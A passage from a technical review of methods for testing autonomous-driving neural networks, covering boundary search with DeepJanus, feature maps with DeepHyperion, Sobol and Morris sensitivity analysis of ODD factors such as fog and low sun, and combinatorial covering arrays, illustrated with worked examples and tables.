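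The check also took place entirely in the simulator. The network that locates points on the face was right on 80.1% of real images but only 43.2% of random simulated ones. Something about the simulated images themselves seems to cause many of this network's errors, so rules learned from those errors could describe a problem that does not occur with real drivers' faces.

SEDE produced no rules for five of the original 31 groups. The simulator could not reproduce four of them. For the fifth, SEDE found no failing images, possibly because the people in the photographs wear jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw. The method is also slow. Its three searches took about 80 hours with the simpler simulator and 400 hours with the more detailed one.

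SEDE can then use its rules to generate more images, which the simulator labels automatically, and retrain the network on them. The next table shows the change in accuracy on real test images, in percentage points, compared with retraining on the same number of random simulator images.

| Network | Accuracy before | Change with SEDE | Change with random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 51.7% | +4.5 | −7.3 |
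| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 51.0% | +18.7 | +4.5 |
| Points on the face | 80.1% | +6.1 | −2.7 |

The rules evidently select more useful training images than random selection does, but the size of the gains is less certain. For each result, the researchers retrained the network three times and kept the version with the best accuracy on the test images, which somewhat inflates all the figures in the table. The test images for head pose also show only one person. A network that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that is ready for use, so the gain of almost 19 points is weak evidence of how much a mature system would improve. Higher accuracy also does not necessarily make a vehicle safer.

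### Pairs on either side of a boundary

Rules show where failures are common. A tester may also want to know how far conditions can change before the first failure. *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents a tool for this purpose, DeepJanus, which searches for pairs of similar inputs, one on which the system works and one on which it fails. The boundary between passing and failing lies between the two inputs.

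For a lane-keeping system, a pair consists of two roads. DeepJanus simulates a drive on each and calculates the margin e, which is half the width of the lane minus the car's largest distance from the centre of the lane. A negative margin means that the car left the lane. The tool minimises this score:

f₂ = e₁ × e₂ if the product is positive, and −1 otherwise

Suppose the lane is 4 m wide and the car drifts up to 1.2 m from the centre on one road and 1.7 m on the other. The margins are 0.8 and 0.3 m, so f₂ is their product, 0.24. DeepJanus then tightens a bend on the second road, and the car drifts 2.1 m. The margin there falls to −0.1 m, which makes the product negative, and f₂ is set to −1, the best possible value. If the car leaves the lane on both roads, the product is positive again, so the score gets worse and the search is steered back towards pairs where the car leaves the lane on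 only one road.

This score alone would accept a thousand near-copies of one pair. DeepJanus therefore keeps an archive of the pairs it has found at the boundary, and maximises a second score:

f₁ = s − k d

Here s is the distance from the new pair to the nearest pair in the archive, d is the distance between the two roads of the new pair, and k is a small constant. The distance between roads depends on how many changes are needed to turn one sequence of points and angles into the other. Rewarding s is a form of novelty search, which favours inputs unlike those already found. In preliminary runs without this reward, the search got stuck and covered only a tiny part of the boundary.

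In the road experiments, a pair enters the archive directly if its distance from its nearest neighbour there exceeds 35. Otherwise it competes with that neighbour, and DeepJanus keeps the pair whose two roads are more alike. The archive therefore holds a spread of pairs, each of which locates the boundary as narrowly as possible. A lower threshold gives more pairs and a more detailed picture of the boundary. DeepJanus adds one step to its basic algorithm, NSGA-II. If a starting road has already led to a pair in the archive, DeepJanus replaces that road's descendants with new pairs made from unused starting roads.

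Riccio and Tonella compared two versions of a lane keeper in the BeamNG simulator. Both used the same kind of steering network, but one learned from drives on a set that included 30 varied roads, and the other only from a single road shaped like a sine wave. The researchers then checked the failing road in each pair against American road design guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet (14.3 m) at the car's speed of 15 mph.

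| Training | Failing roads at the boundary | Roads that meet the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Varied roads | 142 | 1 |
| One road | 229 | 56 |

The well-trained car failed almost only on bends tighter than the guideline allows. Its single failure on a permitted road was on a bend whose radius exceeded the minimum by 11 cm. About a quarter of the roads on which the poorly trained car failed met the guideline. An engineer could use this result directly, because it shows that the well-trained car's failure boundary lies just outside the roads it has to handle, while the poorly trained car's boundary runs through them.

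In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the difference was smaller. People could read 82 of 90 misclassified images at the boundary of a poorly trained classifier and 69 of 90 at the boundary of one with 99.1% accuracy. Good training therefore did not move the boundary out of the range of valid inputs. That may be easier to achieve for a simulated car on an empty road in clear weather, where only the road's shape changes.

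The researchers also measured the size of the region inside the boundary as the average distance of the boundary roads from a straight road. For the passing roads, the average was 56.0 for the well-trained lane keeper and 52.9 for the other, a significant difference. For the failing roads, the averages were 57.2 and 55.6, not a significant difference. This single measure separates the two systems much less clearly than the guideline does.

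DeepJanus samples only part of the boundary, so it can miss a small region of failures on ordinary roads if that region is surrounded by passing roads. Very close pairs also require repeatable simulator results. If the car's largest drift varies by 10 cm from run to run, a road with a margin of 5 cm may pass once and fail the next time. A pair also shows only that a slightly tighter bend turns a pass into a failure on one road, which does not provide a rule for other roads.

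More recent tools let the tester choose which part of the boundary to examine. When DeepJanus alters an image of a 5 until the classifier fails, the image may turn into a 6, a 9 or nothing recognisable. Oliver Weißl, Andrea Stocco and colleagues developed Mimicry, which lets a tester name the second class. It uses a generative model to mix features of the two classes and adjusts the mixture until the classifier is about equally confident in both. For driving, Matteo Biagiola and Paolo Tonella's GenBo keeps the road fixed and changes the car's position, speed and direction. The resulting pairs show which situations the car can still recover from. This helps find gaps in the training data, since a car that normally stays in the middle of its lane rarely encounters such situations. Neither tool directly varies fog, light or rain, so a tester who wants a boundary in terms of the ODD still has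 to search over the ODD factors.

### Maps of interpretable features

A feature map is a grid whose axes are properties that a person can understand, such as the number of turns in a road and the radius of its sharpest bend. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, fill such a grid with the worst input they can find for each cell. Their tool uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune:

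1. DeepHyperion generates a varied set of valid inputs, tests them and places each in the cell that matches its features.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a small change to the input in it.
3. It tests the new input, measures its features and finds its cell, which may be a different one.
4. If that cell is empty, the new input takes it. If not, the input that came closer to a failure stays.

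Suppose a cell holds a road with four turns and a sharpest bend of 22 m, on which the car stayed 0.6 m inside its lane. A new road for the same cell brings the car within 0.2 m of the edge, so it replaces the old one. Inputs compete only within their cell, so this happens even if another cell already contains roads on which the car left the lane completely. DeepHyperion therefore keeps many milder cases that NSGA-II would discard, and the finished map also shows where the system did fairly well.

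The choice of axes determines what the map can explain. To choose them, the four researchers rated 440 generated roads for smoothness, complexity and the range of directions they cover, then looked for formulas that gave similar ratings. The radius of the sharpest bend correlated with their smoothness ratings at 0.58, and the number of turns correlated with their complexity ratings at 0.63. The first correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings, so an axis labelled "smoothness" only roughly matches what people mean by the word. For handwritten digits, they found no usable formula for smoothness and dropped the feature.

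They also used two features of the drive itself, the variation in steering angle and the car's average distance from the centre of the lane. These work well as axes for finding different kinds of failure, but they are not operating conditions. A manufacturer cannot exclude erratic steering from the ODD the way it can exclude roads with bends below 20 m.

Zohdinasab and colleagues ran DeepHyperion ten times on a BeamNG lane keeper, for ten hours each time, with five pairs of features. It found an average of 140 to 213 failing roads per run, depending on the pair, while DeepJanus found about five in the same time. Comparing totals favors DeepHyperion because DeepJanus keeps only pairs of roads that differ clearly from other pairs, but DeepHyperion also had more cells with at least one failure. Its average number of such cells ranged from 10.5 to 53, depending on the features. The highest average,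 48 more than for DeepJanus, came from the map with the two features of the drive as axes, which gives the least information about the ODD.

An empty cell in such a map does not mean that the system is safe there. The grid had up to 25 divisions per feature, or at most 625 cells for two features, and even the fullest of the lane-keeping maps had only 112 filled cells on average. Some of the empty cells may be impossible to fill. For example, a road that turns through every compass direction on bends with a radius of 100 m needs about 200 m of space in each direction, and the roads in the study had to fit into a square of fixed size. Other cells may be possible to fill but hard to reach through small changes, or the search may have run out of time. The map does not distinguish between these cases.

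A filled cell without a failure is only slightly more informative, because it shows that the car stayed in its lane on just the roads the search tried there. The car may still fail on another road with the same number of turns and the same sharpest bend, for example if that bend comes at the end of a long straight or directly after a turn in the other direction.

For cells with failures, Zohdinasab and colleagues calculate the share of inputs that failed. They count a combination of features as highly likely to cause failures if this share is above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 65%. The second condition excludes cells with too few inputs for a reliable estimate. With a 95% interval, a cell where 9 of 10 inputs fail does not qualify, because the lower end is about 60%, but a cell where 18 of 20 fail does, because the lower end is about 70%. However, the interval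 assumes independent random inputs, while DeepHyperion makes new inputs by changing the worst ones found so far. The share in a cell can therefore be well above the failure rate for random roads with the same features, like the share of critical scenarios in a branch of NSGAII-DT's tree.

The same group later improved how the search divides its time. DeepHyperion chooses the input to change at random from the filled cells. DeepHyperion-CS favours inputs whose earlier changes contributed most to filling the map, so it runs fewer simulations in areas it has already explored. DeepAtash starts from a cell that the tester selects, and rewards inputs for getting close to both that cell and a failure. This is useful when the tester knows that a combination of features occurs on the road but is rare in the training data. It also helps to explain empty cells. If a search aimed at one cell still finds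 nothing after several hours, it is more likely that the combination cannot occur, although a poor encoding of the road could have the same effect.

An ODD can have dozens of factors, too many to plot directly. Instance space analysis, which Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues developed to find out which algorithms suit which problems, reduces many features to two dimensions. It first selects the features that best separate good results from bad ones. It then gives each test two coordinates, both weighted sums of these features, with the weights chosen so that the features and the results change as steadily as possible across the plane. Neelofar Neelofar and Aldeida Aleti have applied the method to driving scenarios, using features of the road, the surroundings and the movement of vehicles. Testers can use the resulting map to see whether unsafe scenarios cluster and which parts of the plane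 the tests don't cover.

However, a position on the map no longer corresponds to one set of conditions. If one coordinate is the sum of the number of turns and the car's speed, each scaled from 0 to 1, a winding road at low speed (0.8 and 0.2) gets the same coordinate as a nearly straight road at high speed (0.2 and 0.8). The second coordinate separates some of these cases, but with ten features many different scenarios still end up close together. Features that the tester measures during a drive, such as hard braking, pose the same problem as DeepHyperion's steering angles. They may predict a failure very well because they are part of it.

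## Measuring how much each factor matters

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each factor, and each group of factors, affects the result. Rules, boundary pairs and feature maps describe where failures occur, but they do not rank the factors. A tester with ten ODD factors and a limited number of simulations can use sensitivity analysis to judge which factors to vary finely, which to leave at one value and which combinations matter.

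### Changing one factor at a time

The obvious method is to start from a baseline and change one factor at a time, restoring each before changing the next. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian only when fog and low sun occur together. Fog and low sun are each present in half of the cases, independently of each other. The result Y is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection.

| | High sun | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
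| Clear air | 0 | 0 |
| Fog | 0 | 1 |

The tester starts at midday in clear air. Adding fog leaves Y at 0, and so does lowering the sun after removing the fog. Neither factor seems to have any effect, yet the detector misses a quarter of all pedestrians. Repeating the tests does not help, because the method never combines fog with a low sun (the bottom right cell). If the tester started at midday in fog instead, only the sun would seem to matter.

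Local sensitivity analysis has the same weakness. It estimates the derivative ∂Y/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the result changes with factor i, at a single point. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues review such methods for the car industry in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) and point out that the results can mislead away from that point. For a pass-or-fail result, the derivative is zero everywhere except on the boundary of the failure region.

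Taking larger steps in one-at-a-time tests helps only a little. If the factors' ranges form a cube centred on the baseline, every such test lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills 79% of the cube for two factors (a circle in a square), 52% for three and 0.25% for ten.

Real detectors can also have trouble with fog in poor light. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign in CARLA. They tested all 972 combinations of five weather factors, with three values each, and four levels of occlusion. The standard deviation of the detector YOLOv8's confidence was highest in the thickest fog at night, with the sun 10° below the horizon.

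With ten weather factors instead of five, even a grid without occlusion would need 59,049 runs. The standard deviation can also fail to reveal errors. Vassilev and colleagues measure sensitivity by the disagreement among five detectors, which is zero if all five miss the sign.

### Elementary effects

In 1991 Max Morris published a method that still changes one factor at a time, but from many different starting points. The elementary effect of factor i is the change in the result divided by the size of the step Δ:

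EEᵢ = [f(x with xᵢ + Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

The method has four steps:

1. The tester draws a random starting test and runs it.
2. The tester changes one factor by Δ, runs the new test and records the elementary effect. The next change starts from this new test, and so on until every factor has changed once.
3. The tester repeats this from r random starting tests.
4. For each factor, the tester calculates the mean of the absolute effects and the standard deviation of the effects.

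The mean uses absolute values because effects in opposite directions would otherwise cancel. For example, making a pedestrian set off a second later can prevent a collision in one test and cause one in another.

In the fog example, one sequence might start at midday in clear air. Adding fog changes nothing, so fog's effect is 0. Lowering the sun then causes a miss, so the sun's effect is 1. Over many sequences, fog has an effect of 1 whenever the sun is low and 0 whenever it is high, which gives a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. If fog always had the same effect, the standard deviation would be 0. A high standard deviation means that the factor's effect depends on other factors or that the result does not change steadily with the factor, and the method cannot distinguish between the two.

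Each sequence takes k + 1 runs for k factors, so r sequences take r(k + 1) runs. With 10 factors and 20 sequences, that is 220 runs. The usual purpose is to drop unimportant factors before a more demanding analysis, and the main danger is dropping one that matters. Suppose fog matters only at sun elevations that make up 5% of the range. The chance that all 20 sequences miss them is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Barbedienne and colleagues describe a variant by Henri Sohier and colleagues that reduces this risk by adding repetitions for the factors that seem unimportant.

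### Dividing up the variance

Ilya Sobol's indices, from the early 1990s, measure what share of the variance in a result comes from each factor and each combination of factors. In the fog example, the detector misses a quarter of pedestrians, so the variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

The first-order index of factor i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when factor i has a fixed value and all the others vary. With fog, the average is 1/2, because the sun is low half the time. Without fog, it is 0. These two values are equally likely, so their variance is 1/16. Dividing this by the variance of Y, which is 3/16, gives an index of 1/3 for fog. The index for low sun is also 1/3.

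The interaction index is the share that two factors explain together, minus what each explains alone:

Sᵢⱼ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ]) / Var(Y) − Sᵢ − Sⱼ

Fog and sun together determine the result completely, so the interaction index is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

The total index includes every interaction in which a factor takes part. It measures how much variance remains, on average, when all the other factors are fixed:

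S_Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all factors except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

If the sun is high, fog makes no difference and the remaining variance is 0. If the sun is low, the result is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 1/4. The average of the two variances is 1/8, so the total index of fog is (1/8) / (3/16) = 2/3. This equals its first-order index plus the interaction. The total indices of fog and sun add up to 4/3 because both include the interaction.

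A tester who wants to leave a factor at one value should look at its total index. If the detector missed pedestrians when exactly one of the two conditions was present, both first-order indices would be 0 and the interaction index would be 1. Leaving either factor at one value would then be a serious mistake. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) notes that a factor's first-order and total indices are equal only if its effect simply adds to the effect of the others.

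A group of factors can also have its own index. According to *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024), this is useful when several variables describe one physical quantity. For example, the control points of a simulated road together describe its shape, and the effect of the shape is much easier to interpret than the effect of any single point.

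All these indices are shares, so they do not show how large the variation is. A factor can account for 90% of the variance in a scenario where nothing dangerous happens. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly argues that a 10% reduction in risk in the most hazardous scenario can be worth more than a 90% reduction in a harmless one.

### The number of runs

For a real system, the tester has to estimate the indices from simulations. The usual scheme starts with two tables, A and B, each containing N random tests. For each factor i, the tester copies table A and replaces the column for that factor with the column from B. Each test in A then has a partner that differs from it only in factor i, and the total index is approximately

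S_Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(test in A) − f(its partner)]² / Var(Y)

In the fog example, a test and its partner have different fog values half the time, and this changes the result only if the sun is low. The squared difference is therefore 1 in a quarter of the pairs, and half its average is 1/8, as before. The same runs, together with those in table B, also give the first-order indices. The scheme needs N(k + 2) runs, or 12,000 for 10 factors and N = 1,000.

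| Method, with 10 factors | Runs | Time at 10 s per run | Time at 5 min per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11 | 2 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Morris, r = 20 | 220 | 37 minutes | 18 hours |
| Sobol, N = 1,000 | 12,000 | 33 hours | 42 days |

If Morris's method shows that six of the ten factors hardly matter, the tester can compute Sobol indices for the other four with 6,000 runs, for a total of 6,220 including the runs for Morris's method.

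Even 1,000 tests per table can be too few. In *Scenario-based Parameter Boundary Reduction Approach for Highly Automated Driving Vehicles* (2023), Khatun, Litagin and colleagues simulated a car changing lanes on a motorway in front of a faster or slower vehicle in the next lane. They varied four factors and recorded the time to collision. With N = 1,000, one common formula gave the lane-change gap a total index of −0.55, but a share of the variance can't be negative. With N = 10,000, which took 60,000 runs, three of the four formulas compared still gave some negative first-order indices. Only Jansen's formula, which uses squared differences like the one above, gave none.

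Such numbers of runs are practical when each run only evaluates an equation. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026), which analyses radio links between vehicles and roadside equipment, uses N = 8,192. For driving simulations, testers usually fit a surrogate model to fewer runs and compute the indices from the surrogate. A search can use a surrogate in a similar way to find failures.

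### Indices from a polynomial

Polynomial chaos fits a polynomial to the results of the runs and calculates the indices from its coefficients. For the fog example, let a be 1 in fog and −1 in clear air, and let b be 1 for low sun and −1 for high sun. Then:

Y = 1/4 + a/4 + b/4 + ab/4

The expression equals 1 when a = b = 1 and 0 for the other three combinations. The terms a, b and ab are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the variance of Y is the sum of their squared coefficients, 3 × 1/16. Each term contributes one third of the variance, so the two first-order indices and the interaction index are each 1/3. For continuous factors, the method uses longer polynomials whose terms are uncorrelated under the factors' distributions.

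In *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) measured how sensitive a network that inspects weld seams is to brightness, rotation and tilt. They created 1,000 versions of one image, varying brightness from 0 to 2 times the original, rotation from −30° to 30° and tilt from −20° to 20°. They then fitted a fourth-order polynomial, which has 35 coefficients for three factors, with a relative error of 0.057.

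| | Brightness | Rotation | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.171 | 0.030 | 0.162 |
| Rotation | | 0.110 | 0.096 |
| Tilt | | | 0.370 |

The diagonal contains the first-order indices, and the other cells contain the interactions between two factors. The interaction among all three is 0.061, and the seven values add up to 1. A factor's total index is the sum of all the values that involve it, which gives 0.69 for tilt, 0.42 for brightness and 0.30 for rotation. Brightness matters much more than its first-order index of 0.17 suggests, mainly because its effect depends on the tilt. The paper's text gives 0.03 as the influence of brightness and of rotation individually, but this is the value of their interaction.

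These results apply to one image, and Bahr and colleagues leave open whether they hold for others. The results also depend on the output they chose to analyse, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to a class. This output has no upper or lower limit and is easier to fit with a polynomial than p, but it treats a rise in p from 0.999 to 0.9999 as about equal to a rise from 0.5 to 0.91. A factor can therefore get a high index by changing the confidence of a network that is already almost certain.

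Bahr and colleagues also tested a network that BMW uses to check the emblems on new cars. This time they physically changed the lighting and rotation and took 100 photographs. The first-order indices were 0.229 for brightness and 0.368 for rotation, and their interaction had the largest index, 0.403. But the polynomial's relative error was 0.23, so the small difference between 0.403 and 0.368 is not reliable.

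### Indices from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process can replace the polynomial. A tester can also use the uncertainty of its predictions to work out how uncertain the indices are. Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues used this method with 100 simulations in *Scenario Optimisation and Sensitivity Analysis for Safe Automated Driving Using Gaussian Processes* (2021). The scheme with two tables and N = 1,000 would have needed 7,000 simulations for their five factors.

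In the paper's scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car in front of an automated vehicle with a radar sensor. The result is the shortest time to collision. The paper gives two sets of values for this scenario.

| Factor | Share of variance | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's speed | 28.0% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Pedestrian's speed | 17.5% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Distance when the pedestrian steps out | 0% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
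| Sensor range | 0% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sensor's field of view | 0% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Interaction of the two speeds | 54.5% | | |

The two sets contradict each other. The first-order indices add up to 0.96, which leaves 4% of the variance for all interactions together, but the first column attributes more than half of the variance to a single interaction. Batsch and colleagues suggest that the distance may represent the interaction between the speeds. With independent factors, though, there is only one way to divide the variance, so at least one set must be wrong. A tester who relied on the first column would stop varying the distance, which is the second most important factor according to the other two columns.

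In every set, the sensor settings hardly matter, and the vehicle's speed is the most important single factor. Repeating the analysis with another 100 runs would show whether the indices are stable.

### Factors that vary together

Dividing the variance among factors depends on the factors being independent, but many ODD factors are not. Fog is common around sunrise, when the sun is low, and rain comes with clouds. Limits that depend on another condition, such as a lower top speed in rain, also make factors dependent.

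Suppose fog and low sun occur together in 40% of cases, neither occurs in another 40%, and each occurs alone in 10%. The detector is the same as before, so it now misses 40% of pedestrians, and the variance of the outcome is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The miss rate is 80% in fog and 0 in clear air. The variance of these two rates is 0.16, which gives fog a first-order index of 2/3. Low sun has the same index. Together, the two factors seem to explain 133% of the variance, because each index also includes the other factor's effect.

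*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley effects, a measure from game theory that avoids this. To calculate them, the tester adds the factors one by one, records how much each new factor increases the explained share of the variance, and averages the increases over all possible orders. If fog comes first, it explains 2/3 and the sun adds the remaining 1/3. If the sun comes first, the values are reversed. Each factor therefore averages 1/2. The effects always add up to 1.

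The original, independent version of the example also gives 1/2 for each factor, so a Shapley effect does not show whether a factor matters through an interaction or through its correlation with another factor. It can even be positive for a factor that has no effect on the system. For example, if humidity rises with fog, humidity may have a positive Shapley effect although the detector does not respond to it.

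### One number per run

Sobol indices require a single number for each run, but a drive produces a series of positions, speeds and detections. Testers usually reduce this series to a minimum, a maximum or an average. According to Barbedienne and colleagues, this loses information about how the result develops over time. It can also change how the factors rank. A short burst of glare might barely affect the average detection rate, yet determine the longest gap between detections.

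Vassilev and colleagues check whether the detectors' average confidence in the stop sign reaches 0.75 before the car is within 25.55 m of it, roughly the stopping distance at 30 mph on a dry road. Their formula gives a stopping distance of 50.7 m on wet asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.25. They used the dry-road distance in all weather, so their results include the effect of rain on the images but not on braking. If the required distance changed with the weather, rain would probably matter more.

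### Ranges and frequencies

An index also depends on the range the tester chooses for each factor. Suppose the smallest distance to a pedestrian falls by 0.1 m for each extra km/h of speed and each extra mm/h of rain. The tester varies speed from 40 to 60 km/h and rain from 0 to 10 mm/h, the limit in the Capri trial. Speed changes the distance by up to 2 m and rain by up to 1 m. If the values are evenly spread, the variance each factor causes is proportional to the square of its change, so the indices are 4/5 = 0.8 for speed and 1/5 = 0.2 for rain.

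If the tester widens the range for rain to 50 mm/h, rain can change the distance by up to 5 m. The indices become 4/29 = 0.14 for speed and 25/29 = 0.86 for rain. This reverses the ranking, even though the vehicle responds to each mm/h of rain as before. For an analysis of the ODD, the ranges should match the ODD's limits rather than the ranges the simulator allows.

How often each value occurs matters too. The next table uses the original detector. Fog and sun are independent again, and the sun is low in half of the cases.

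| Share of cases with fog | First-order index of fog | First-order index of low sun |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.82 |

Fog accounts for most of the difference between hits and misses when it is rare, but the result depends mainly on the sun when fog is almost always present.

Khatun and colleagues found a similar change in their lane-change scenario. With values from drone recordings of a German motorway, the most important factor was the speed of the vehicle behind. With evenly spread values, it was the speed of the car changing lanes. The analysis of the recordings had only three factors because they did not contain the duration of the lane change. The differences were also small. With evenly spread values, for example, the total indices of the two speeds were 0.86 and 0.83. The study is therefore weak evidence for either ranking, but it is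 a better reason to report the distributions with every ranking.

### Sensitivity of failure

The factors that change a system's performance most are not always the ones that make it fail. Suppose a vehicle has two braking settings, each used in half of the tests. In clear air, it stops 10 m from a pedestrian with the early setting and 2 m away with the late one. One test in ten has dense fog, in which the vehicle hits the pedestrian with either setting, so the distance is 0. The first-order index for distance is 0.73 for the braking setting and 0.18 for fog. For collisions, it is 0 for the braking setting and 1 for fog. An engineer who used the distance indices to choose which factor to work on would choose the braking setting, even though it has no effect on collisions in these tests.

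A failure threshold can also create interactions. Suppose a detector's confidence is 0.9 at midday in clear air, and fog and low sun each reduce it by 0.3. The two effects add up, so each factor has an index of 1/2 for the confidence and there is no interaction. But if the detector reports a pedestrian only when its confidence is at least 0.5, it misses the pedestrian only in fog with low sun, where the confidence is 0.3. This is the example from the beginning of the section, which has an interaction of 1/3. Changing one factor at a time would have revealed both effects if the tester had recorded the confidence instead of the misses.

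In Batsch and colleagues' other scenario, an automated vehicle approaches the end of a traffic jam on a bend, and the result is whether it collides. The first-order indices add up to 0.68, compared with 0.96 for the time to collision in the pedestrian scenario. The vehicle's speed has a total index of 0.62, about twice its first-order index of 0.31. Stronger interactions would be expected with a pass-or-fail result, though the scenarios also differ in other ways.

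Khatun and colleagues' results suggest how misleading it could be to rank factors by their effect on performance. The lane-change gap had a total index close to zero for the time to collision. But when they separately looked for collision-free ranges of the factors, they had to restrict the gap from 0–80 m to 64–80 m, while the top-ranked factor, the speed of the car changing lanes, kept its whole range. The comparison is rough because the safe ranges depend on the order in which they varied the factors.

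Researchers in structural reliability, who study rare events such as the collapse of a bridge, have developed measures for this purpose. Target sensitivity analysis replaces each result with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, then calculates the usual indices. The variance of this new result is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of failure. Conditional sensitivity analysis uses only the failures and measures how much each factor affects their severity, such as the speed of an impact.

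The difficulty is collecting enough failures. Monteiro and colleagues explain that estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ to within about 10% takes around 10ʳ⁺² random runs. If one run in 1,000 fails, that means 100,000 runs, which would take one computer almost a year at five minutes per simulation.

First-order indices can also be calculated from the failures alone, if p is known:

Sᵢ = p / (1 − p) × Var(gᵢ(Xᵢ) / fᵢ(Xᵢ))

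Here fᵢ describes how often each value of factor i occurs in all tests, and gᵢ how often it occurs among the failures. In the original example, fog occurs in half of all tests and in every failure, so the ratio gᵢ/fᵢ is 2 for fog and 0 for clear air. The variance of these two values is 1 and p / (1 − p) is 1/3, so their product, the index, is again 1/3. The failures must be a fair sample of those that random testing would find, which an ordinary search does not provide.

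Reliability engineers can obtain such a sample with fewer runs. In importance sampling, they run more tests in dangerous conditions and weight the results to correct for this. In subset sampling, they move towards the failures in stages. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) computes sensitivity indices from the resulting failures with almost no extra computation. The method can compute first-order indices for any number of factors, but total indices only when there are few factors.

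The samples still have to be large. In Monteiro and colleagues' 30-factor example, the estimates for large groups stabilized after about 5,000 to 6,000 failures. In a ten-factor model of forest fires, they used 5,400 failures, but their estimates did not match the reference values.

Rare failures also make the indices less informative. Suppose fog and low sun each occur in one case in 100, and the detector fails only when both occur, which is one case in 10,000. Both first-order indices are 0.01 and both total indices are 0.99. Any other condition that is rare and necessary for the failure would get similar values, so the indices identify the conditions involved but give little basis for ranking them.

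*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) instead measures how the failure probability changes when the distribution of one factor changes. In the original example, raising the share of cases with fog from 50% to 60% increases the miss rate from 25% to 30%. Unlike with a share of the variance, a manufacturer can use this result to estimate how the same vehicle would perform in a foggier town.

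## Testing combinations of factors

Sensitivity analysis can show that fog and low sun matter mainly in combination, but estimating an interaction index often takes thousands of runs. Trying every such combination at least once takes far fewer. Combinatorial testing, a method from conventional software testing, does this with a covering array, a small set of tests that contains every combination of values of any two factors, or of any three or more if the tester chooses.

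### Counting the combinations

Suppose a tester gives each of ten ODD factors four values, such as no fog, light, moderate and dense fog. Running all 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible tests would take almost ten years at five minutes each. A tester who only wants to cover every pair of values from two different factors has 720 pairs to cover, because ten factors form 45 pairs and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values. Each test covers 45 of the 720, one for each pair of factors, so at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests are needed.

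With ten factors, 16 tests are not enough. They would have to contain every pair of values exactly once, so each value would appear in four tests. Any one test would then share its fog value with three other tests, its sun value with three others, and so on. These would all be different tests, because two tests that agree on two factors repeat a pair. There are only 15 other tests, so 16 tests can cover at most five factors. For ten factors, common tools need around 30.

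| Factors combined | Combinations of values | Contained in one test | Minimum number of tests | Time at 5 min per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 45 | 16 | 1.3 hours |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | 64 | 5.3 hours |
| 4 | 53,760 | 210 | 256 | 21 hours |
| 6 | 860,160 | 210 | 4,096 | 14 days |

### Building a covering array

The following array covers all pairs of four factors with two values each. Testing every combination would take 16 tests.

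| Test | Air | Sun | Road | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | high | dry | visible |
| 2 | clear | low | wet | partly hidden |
| 3 | fog | high | wet | partly hidden |
| 4 | fog | low | dry | partly hidden |
| 5 | fog | low | wet | visible |

A common algorithm, IPOG, builds such arrays one factor at a time. Tests 1 to 4 already contain every pair of values for air, sun and road. To add the stop sign, IPOG extends each of these tests with a value for the sign, then adds new tests for any pairs still missing. With the values in the table, the first four tests never pair a visible sign with fog, low sun or a wet road, so test 5 adds all three pairs. IPOG goes through the tests in turn and picks the value that adds the most new pairs to each, which in this example leads to six tests, one more than necessary.

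If a pair of values causes a failure whatever the other factors are, at least one test in the array will fail. The array can also help find the cause. Suppose only test 2 fails. Three of its six pairs also occur in tests that passed, so if a single pair is responsible, it must be clear air combined with low sun, a wet road or a partly hidden sign.

A failure that depends on three values together can go undetected. For example, no test in the array combines low sun, clear air and a dry road, so the tests would miss a detector that fails only in those conditions. The tester must also tell the tool in advance which combinations are impossible, because deleting an impossible test afterwards would also remove the possible pairs it contains.

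According to *Autonomous Systems*, a web page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, all or nearly all failures involve at most six factors. Its example from driving is a fatal crash that involved four factors: a white truck, a bright sky behind it, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. Much of the evidence for this limit comes from conventional software, such as servers and databases, where a fault often depends on a few conditions in the code. A neural network combines thousands of pixel values to produce each output, so there is less reason to expect such a limit.

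### Finding gaps in image datasets

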